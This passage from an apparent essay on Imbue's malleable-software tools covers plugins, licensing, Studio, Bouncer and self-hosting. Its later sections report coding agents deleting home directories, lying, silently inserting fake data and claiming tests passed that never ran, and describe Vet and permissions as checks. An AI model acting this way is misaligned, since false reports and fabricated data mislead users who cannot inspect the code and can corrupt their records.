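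Qiu saw two ways to deal with this, though she called her answer a conjecture she had made up on the spot. One is to leave the core of the program alone and add layers around it. Plugins work this way, and so does an idea Litt brought up from the computer scientist David Harel, in which a program is a list of rules that people change by adding exceptions. The vendor's rule might require a smoking history at every visit, and the clinic could add "except mole checks". The exception still holds when the vendor updates the rest of the program.

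The other way is to change the core and have AI repair whatever breaks. Imbue's programmers write tests that describe what a program should do, and in theory an AI could completely rewrite the program's internals as long as the tests still passed. Qiu admitted that this didn't work well in practice, because Imbue's tests didn't capture everything its software did. Litt was still hopeful. He guessed that 80% of the repairs in a typical fork are routine, and that AI would eventually handle most of those and leave the tricky ones to people.

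The best evidence for adding layers comes from Matuschak. Obsidian, a popular note-taking program, uses a text editor called CodeMirror that consists almost entirely of plugins. Each plugin specifies changes, such as a yellow background on a certain phrase, rather than altering the document directly, and CodeMirror combines the changes from all the plugins by fixed rules. Matuschak had coding agents build two elaborate plugins. One finds the passages in a book that he has quoted aloud in a voice recording, and the other plays a recording in step with its transcript. When he switched both on, they worked together, although neither contained any code written for the other.

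Matuschak had given up on writing such plugins because they were so intricate. By early 2026, agents could build them without him checking the code. Better AI also makes the layered approach more practical, but someone still has to design a core that supports it, and he thinks few word processors besides Obsidian have one.

The doctor's first change, dropping the smoking question, is an exception to a rule, and a well-designed record system could accept it as a layer. Making room for two responsible doctors changes how the system stores its data, so she would need to alter the core. Every part that uses the field, from appointment letters to billing, may be built for a single name, so she would then have to rely on tests. AI can write many more tests than Imbue's programmers could in 2025, but someone still has to know that the letters should go to both doctors.

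### Who answers for faults, and who gets paid

In the mid-1990s Apple had a system called OpenDoc, which let people build documents out of small components from different companies. Litt, who has studied its history, told Qiu that one of its problems was knowing whom to call when something broke. A customer with a support contract for an ordinary application calls the company that made it, but when the parts come from several companies, each can blame another.

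A modified record system has the same problem. If a drug warning stops appearing, the vendor will suspect the clinic's changes, and may be right. Users also can't easily tell how well built software is. Litt said that nobody would mistake a balsa-wood model of a bridge for the Golden Gate, but that a tool made in five minutes can look just like one that a company maintains. Imbue had tried giving code a report card, but Qiu found it very hard to choose the criteria.

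Qiu's proposal for paying the people who maintain software is called Common Source. Users would get the source code and could change it, but they would still pay its creators, perhaps by subscription. They would mainly be paying for upkeep, so they could stop if the software broke and nobody fixed it. Qiu imagines most important software running from a public commons of such code. But she thinks the creators may no longer be able to help a user whose version differs too much from the original.

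Several licences already fall between open and closed source, although Qiu told Decoder that nothing like Common Source does. Fair Source has offered a licence under which companies publish their code and organisations pay once they pass a set number of users. In July 2025 Sourcebot (2025) moved its core product to a licence that lets people read, modify and share the code but not use it in a competing product. FUTO, which publishes software under its own terms, complains that many "source available" licences charge for access and let customers share the code only with other paying organisations. The new part of Common Source is the commons. Users' changes would circulate there and the creators would still earn money, but Qiu hadn't explained how the payments would work.

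Litt loved the idea but had doubts. He said that many businesses built on open source have failed, and that anyone with the code can now probably use AI to make a legally distinct copy. Qiu, by contrast, thinks the economics of software can change because code has become so easy to reproduce. They may both be right about different products. A hospital pays for years of fixes and for someone to call at night, which a copy of the code doesn't provide. The maker of a simple to-do app has much less to sell once her users have the source code.

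Toward the end of the conversation, Litt asked who would pay for the AI edits that users make. He said AI coding makes economic sense today because most of its heavy users are building software for millions of people. The doctor's edit serves one clinic. Qiu didn't answer him and moved on to cultural norms. Cheaper models reduce the cost of the first edit, but a fork may need more work after every update, and neither the vendor nor the doctor has an obvious reason to pay for that work.

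### Whether people want to

Qiu often hears the objection that people don't want to modify their software, and Litt half agrees. He says that even as a nerd, he doesn't want to change most of his software most of the time, but he thinks it matters that he can when something gets in the way. His interest in the subject began at an education startup that sold software to thousands of schools. Teachers kept exporting their data to Excel, sometimes just to change a colour that made the children feel bad or a word that was politically sensitive. The spreadsheets were ugly and full of bugs, but they did what the schools wanted.

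Glenn McDonald, who builds prototypes at Imbue, worries more about whether people will want to change their software. His September 2025 essay *Choices and Knives* compares today's software to vending machines and argues for software that is more like a kitchen. A vending machine offers choices but no say over what goes into it, and adding more snacks doesn't change that. He calls Amazon "a very large vending machine". In a kitchen, people start with ingredients and knives and decide what to make. Litt makes a similar point about app stores with his food court comparison, but McDonald adds that people have to want to make their own decisions and not hand them to a few AI "oracles".

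People may need persuading to want different software. *Idea Tools for Participatory Intelligence* contrasts early personal computers, which started with a blank screen and waited, with today's programs, which push recommendations at their users. Glenn McDonald worked on music recommendations at Spotify for ten years. In Zhang's *Glenn McDonald*, a profile on Imbue's website, he says that getting people to want different software is like getting them to want unfamiliar music. The comparison is a bit discouraging, since many people are happy with the music they know. A doctor who is already annoyed with her software is easier to persuade.

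She may not have to make the change herself, either. The anthropologist Bonnie Nardi studied how offices use spreadsheets and found that people usually ask a colleague who is very good at them for help. Researchers call such colleagues local developers. They know the work and sit nearby, and Litt thinks malleable software should be designed around them. The IT analyst filled this role for Gawande's neurosurgeon. Relying on local developers is a more believable future than every doctor editing her own records, but it gives the doctor less control than Qiu's phrase suggests, because she depends on a colleague who may be busy, disagree with her or leave.

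AI could do some of a local developer's work, but Litt worries that it will leave out the teaching and so could keep people from developing the skills it was meant to help them build. After a colleague spends an hour showing him how a formula works, he may be able to write the next one himself. If an AI produces the formula in five seconds, he may not notice a mistake, and he learns nothing even if the formula is right.

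Qiu answered that software can also teach. Imbue was testing a feature that suggests improvements to people's code, and some users told the company they hadn't known they shouldn't leave a secret key in plain text. Those users were already building software, though, and they had to read the suggestion to learn from it. Litt admitted that he now gets AI to write most of his typed commands, including long ones he doesn't fully understand, and then just presses enter.

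## What Imbue built, and whether non-programmers gain control, 2025 to 2026

Imbue started with people who already write software, offering engineers a research preview of Sculptor in April 2025. At that stage, Sculptor mainly looked for faults. A programmer connected her code, Sculptor checked it for missing tests, memory leaks and similar problems, and agents worked on fixes in a sandbox, where a mistake couldn't damage her copy. She could read each fix before accepting it. She could also write her own checks in ordinary language, for example that error messages should be informative.

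The long-term aim was to let anyone build maintainable software without years of training. Qiu admitted in 2025 that the apps people make by prompting an AI tend to be flimsy and hard to extend. Her remedy was to build good engineering practices into the tool, so that users would get tests and checks without having to know they needed them.

### From one product to a dozen

The autumn 2025 release put more emphasis on running agents in parallel. In a *Show HN* post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Albrecht (username thejash) presented Sculptor as an interface for several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each in its own container. He wrote that without containers, Claude Code could delete a user's home directory. A feature called Pairing Mode copied changes both ways between an agent's container and the programmer's editor, so that agent and programmer could work on the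 same code at once. Imbue's *The missing UI for Claude Code* describes the user as the architect and the agents as handling the details.

One reader asked whether this was a pivot, since Imbue had raised its money to train models. Albrecht answered that so many good open models had come out that Imbue now concentrated on coding agents. It had trained some models of its own, but its first product ran on Anthropic's. He hoped everything would eventually be open, including the underlying model.

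Imbue kept the fault-finding part of the preview as Suggestions, which uses language models and ordinary testing tools to check what the agents have written. Qiu told the forum that it caught bugs and "times when Claude lies to you". Imbue turned Suggestions on by default on 1 December, although users could switch it off to save money (Imbue, 2025).

Albrecht wrote on Imbue's Substack in January 2026 that many people kept using Sculptor week after week, but he gave no numbers. He and Qiu were still disillusioned. They thought the rush to add features had turned Imbue into an ordinary startup, so they decided to replace the single top-down product with smaller open projects that employees would propose and run themselves. Within weeks, Imbue had a dozen projects going with a team of the same size. Albrecht counted user interviews among the startup habits that are fine but "not what matters".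 Playing down user interviews is odd for Imbue, because most of its staff are engineers and most of the people it wants to reach are not.

The new goal was an open agent ecosystem, which in Imbue's *We build tools that put software under your control* means that people can "understand, modify, and verify" their agents. According to Imbue's transcript of an event that spring, Qiu told guests that many tools towards this goal would follow within months. The first ones were again mostly for programmers. By the dates on Imbue's *Blog*, the company introduced seven tools between late February and the end of April 2026, and only Bouncer, a social media filter, was for the general public. The others included Latchkey, which handles agents' login credentials, and mngr, which runs large numbers of agents. Imbue also released Catalyst, which AI Engineer's *Imbue* describes as an experimental tool for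 improving code and models against measurable goals.

Sculptor is now open source, and programmers can write plugins for it. Imbue advertises that it works with any model, but models other than Claude are available through an experimental setting, and users still need a paid Claude plan. Imbue also says that users' data never leaves their machines, which can't be true of the code that Claude reads, because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers.

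The current version separates agents with Git worktrees, which are extra working folders for the same project, so that two agents don't overwrite each other's changes. Albrecht's reason for using containers was to keep agents away from the rest of the computer, which worktrees alone don't do.

### Tools for everyone else

By November 2026, the three products on Imbue's home page, *Your tools should work for you, not the company that built them*, were Studio, Bouncer and Cloud in a Bottle. The table compares them with Sculptor.

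| Tool | Usable without programming | What the user can change | Where it runs | Whose AI model it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sculptor | No | Everything, including the source code | The user's Mac or Linux computer | Claude; others through an experimental setting |
| Studio (beta) | Yes, by design | Her apps, by asking for changes, and what agents may access | An Apple Silicon Mac or a cloud that Imbue manages | Claude in earlier versions; Imbue no longer says |
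| Bouncer | Yes | Filters and choice of model; the program only by rebuilding it | A browser or iPhone, with filtering on Imbue's servers by default | An open model by default |
| Cloud in a Bottle | Largely, if Imbue manages the server | Which apps she runs, and where | An old laptop, a rented server or one from Imbue | None |

Studio comes closest to what Qiu has been asking for since 2023. According to Imbue's *Studio*, a user describes a tool she wants, and Studio helps her design it, builds it, connects it to services such as Gmail or Notion, and changes it when she asks. She can share the tool and decide whether others may use it or also edit it. She gives instructions in a conversation, but the work ends up in an app, which fits the narrower version of Qiu's case against chat. Studio is still in beta, with a waitlist, and runs only on recent Macs.

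The product seems to have had two earlier names, Minds in August 2026 and Mind in September. Qiu's September endorsement reappears in November with only the product's name changed. Imbue's *Minds* described the software as Claude plus ready-made connections, and users brought their own Claude subscription. A month later, Imbue's *Your personal digital HQ* advertised switching between Claude, ChatGPT and open models, but in the FAQ on the same page Imbue still said that the software ran on Claude and that open models were on the way.

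In both months Imbue also made the source code available. In September it gave a good reason, that people should be able to inspect software before they build their digital lives on it. In November it described Studio without mentioning the source code or the model. Perhaps Imbue thinks non-technical users don't care, but users who don't know whose model they depend on can't plan for losing it, and people who can read code can't check Studio's code for them unless it is public.

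Imbue gives no figures for how many people without a programming background have finished a tool in Studio, or still use one a month later. It offers three testimonials, including one from Qiu and one from Ming Yin, a recruiter on Imbue's staff list. The September page had a few from people outside the company, including an MIT student and a technical marketer called Vito, who had "a whole graveyard of dashboards" made with Claude Code before he tried Mind. His experience fits the flimsiness Qiu described, but one satisfied customer doesn't show that Studio's apps last longer.

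### A feed filter and a server at home

The Bouncer extension provides part of what Qiu wanted in her 2025 essay, a feed that users choose for themselves. In Imbue's *Bouncer* (2026), Millan Philipose writes that X's algorithm made him angry and that he couldn't stop scrolling. When he gave up its "For You" tab, he felt happier, but he missed local politics and the events where he had made friends. With Bouncer, users list what they don't want to see, such as "crypto" or "arrogance". A language model compares the text and images of each new post with the list, and the extension hides posts that match.

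She can look through the hidden posts, read the model's reason for removing each one, and restore any of them. In November 2026 the Chrome Web Store showed 10,000 users for Imbue's *Bouncer* and an average rating of 4.5 from 55 ratings. That count excludes people who use it in Firefox or on an iPhone, but it is tiny compared with a social network's audience.

Bouncer can only remove posts from a user's feed. X's algorithm still decides which posts to send and in what order, although Imbue says it soon adjusts to what the user no longer looks at, which may well improve her feed. If she wanted her friends' posts at the top, she would have to change the program. Bouncer's code is public, but she would need to edit it, build it with programmers' tools and load it into Chrome in developer mode. At the point of use, she can change only the settings that Imbue thought of, although these are very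 flexible.

Bouncer leaves its users less dependent on a company's model than Studio does. A user can run the filtering entirely on her own laptop with Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, so no company can cut off her access to the model or see what she filters. A small model can do this because sorting posts is much easier than building an app from a description.

Polizzi (2026) argues in *Cloud in a Bottle* that where software runs decides whose interests it serves. Open-source developers used to give their programs away, and people ran them on their own PCs. Web software costs money to serve, so almost everything on the web is now run by a company that needs to earn the money back through advertising, tracking or fees. If individuals could easily put software online for themselves, developers could give it away again.

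The tool turns a computer into a personal server with a dashboard and a catalogue of apps that install in one click. Cloud in Bottle's *Your corner of the cloud* lists a password manager, a media server and Minecraft among the apps. In June, Imbue's *OpenHost* described what appears to be the same project under the name OpenHost. People who hosted it themselves still had to supply their own domain and security certificate, and Imbue estimated that getting started would take another 15 to 20 minutes. Imbue handled all this for people who rented a server from it, and they could move off that server later.

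Someone who can easily install the server may still not know how to maintain it. If she runs it on an old laptop, she needs to back it up before the laptop fails. She can rent the server instead, but then she relies on Imbue much as she relied on the companies she was leaving, with the important difference that she can take her apps elsewhere. Running an app on her own server also doesn't make the app easier to change. The server's closest link to malleable software is that it accepts anything that runs in a container, which could include an app an agent wrote for her.

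### When the user can't read the code

Qiu's programme depends on people noticing when their software is wrong. *Beyond the Prototype* (Albrecht, 2025) describes an agent that reports adding 59 lines of code. The programmer can read every line, or merge the change and hope it works. Albrecht didn't like either option, but someone who can't read code has only the second option.

Reading code takes time even for people who can do it. An early tester on Hacker News, who had previously worked with some of the Imbue team, built most of a web app with Sculptor while he cooked dinner and painted the app's landing page. He wrote that his time had shifted from producing code to reviewing it. Another commenter found the interface understandable "even for someone without a coding background", which is encouraging, but the code behind a clear interface can still be wrong.

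One of Studio's own examples is a tool that sorts a company's transactions into accounting categories by looking up how the company treated similar ones before. According to *Vet* (Laack, 2026), an agent that gets stuck may silently put in fake data, or say that tests passed when it never ran them. If the agent couldn't connect to the accounting system and made up the transactions, a programmer might find the fake data in the code, but a bookkeeper would just see a full table. She would probably catch invented suppliers, because she knows the real ones, but she might take months to notice that the tool puts refunds in the wrong category. She also couldn't tell from her screen if the tool let a former colleague read the accounts through an old link.

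Bouncer's users can check its work more easily, because they can read a hidden post and judge whether it should have been hidden. People without programming skills can check software well when its mistakes show up in something they understand, but security holes and lost records mostly don't show up that way.

Newer models have removed many of the limits that Imbue was working around, largely as Albrecht predicted in June 2025. He expected better models and agents to solve problems such as long contexts, cost and speed within three to 24 months, and advised builders to leave those problems alone. Codex users now hand over tasks that would take a person more than a day, and Matuschak's agents wrote plugins that he had given up on writing himself. He didn't check their code, but he knows how to program and could have looked at it if something had broken.

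A more capable agent still has to tell its user when something has gone wrong. If it doesn't mention that a file was missing, a programmer can find out by looking through the project. The bookkeeper has only the agent's report, so the omission harms her more, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes overall.

### Having AI check the AI

Imbue's main tool for checking the work of coding agents is Vet, a program from March 2026. It gives a language model the code changes, the user's request and the agent's conversation, asks it to look for problems, and filters the results into a list. Because it includes the conversation, Vet can detect when an agent claimed to have run tests but didn't. People who can't read code need this kind of check, but Vet runs where programmers work, on the command line, in a team's automated checks or inside a coding agent. Imbue doesn't say whether Studio uses it.

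Laack writes that Vet finds errors "with high precision" but gives no figures. Precision is the share of a checker's warnings that are correct. A checker that gives one correct warning and misses nine faults has perfect precision, but the bookkeeper's problem is the nine faults it missed. False warnings can also hurt her, because an agent may respond to one by "fixing" code that worked. Imbue evidently knows this, since in April 2026 it published a research post called *How AI code review can make correct code worse*. A model may also miss the same errors when reviewing code that it missed when writing it. Vet works with models from any provider, so a careful user could have one company's model check another's.

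In his talk to engineers, Albrecht made a suggestion that might suit non-programmers better. He proposed first writing down what users should be able to do, then having an agent turn that into tests. In an online shop, for example, clicking "add" should make an item appear in the cart, and removing the item should make it disappear. Anyone can read that plan and try it out by hand. The bookkeeper could write that a refund must go in the same category as the original purchase. But she would still have to think of refunds, and she probably wouldn't think of the former colleague's link.

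Albrecht also suggested generating tests for code that already seems right and keeping the ones that pass. These tests can catch later changes in the code's behavior, but if the code handled refunds wrongly from the start, they will preserve the error. He offered no measurements for any of these methods. The code report card might have given users a simple verdict, but Qiu found it hard to decide what to grade.

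Studio, as Imbue describes it, makes checking harder in one respect. Imbue compares it to a dedicated engineer and says it builds in good engineering while "stripping away the technical complexity", tests the apps, fixes bugs, and spares the user any upkeep. That is a reasonable service to sell to a busy recruiter, but it is close to the delegation that Qiu was sceptical of in 2024, and users have to trust what Imbue elsewhere wants them to be able to verify.

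Permissions protect people without requiring them to understand any code. In Studio, an agent can use a connected service only through permissions the user has turned on, and she can revoke them at any time. In September Imbue said its controls were finer than Gmail's own, so that an agent could label emails without being able to delete them. If the bookkeeper lets her tool read the accounts but not change them, it can suggest a wrong category but can't enter it in the accounts.

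Apps within a user's own workspace were less isolated from one another, at least in September. They all shared one machine, so a user's to-do app could read her email app's data. Imbue presented this as an advantage over Lovable, a rival app builder that keeps each app's database separate. Sharing data this way is convenient, but a fault in one app may expose the data of all the others. Polizzi rejected YunoHost, an existing self-hosting system, for a similar weakness.

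Permissions also can't help much when a tool needs broad access to be useful. Qiu used Studio to make an email tool that shows her which messages need a reply and, with one click, archives the rest and unsubscribes her from their senders. Her inbox went from 3,700 emails to 40. To check whether any of the archived emails needed a reply, she would have to read them.
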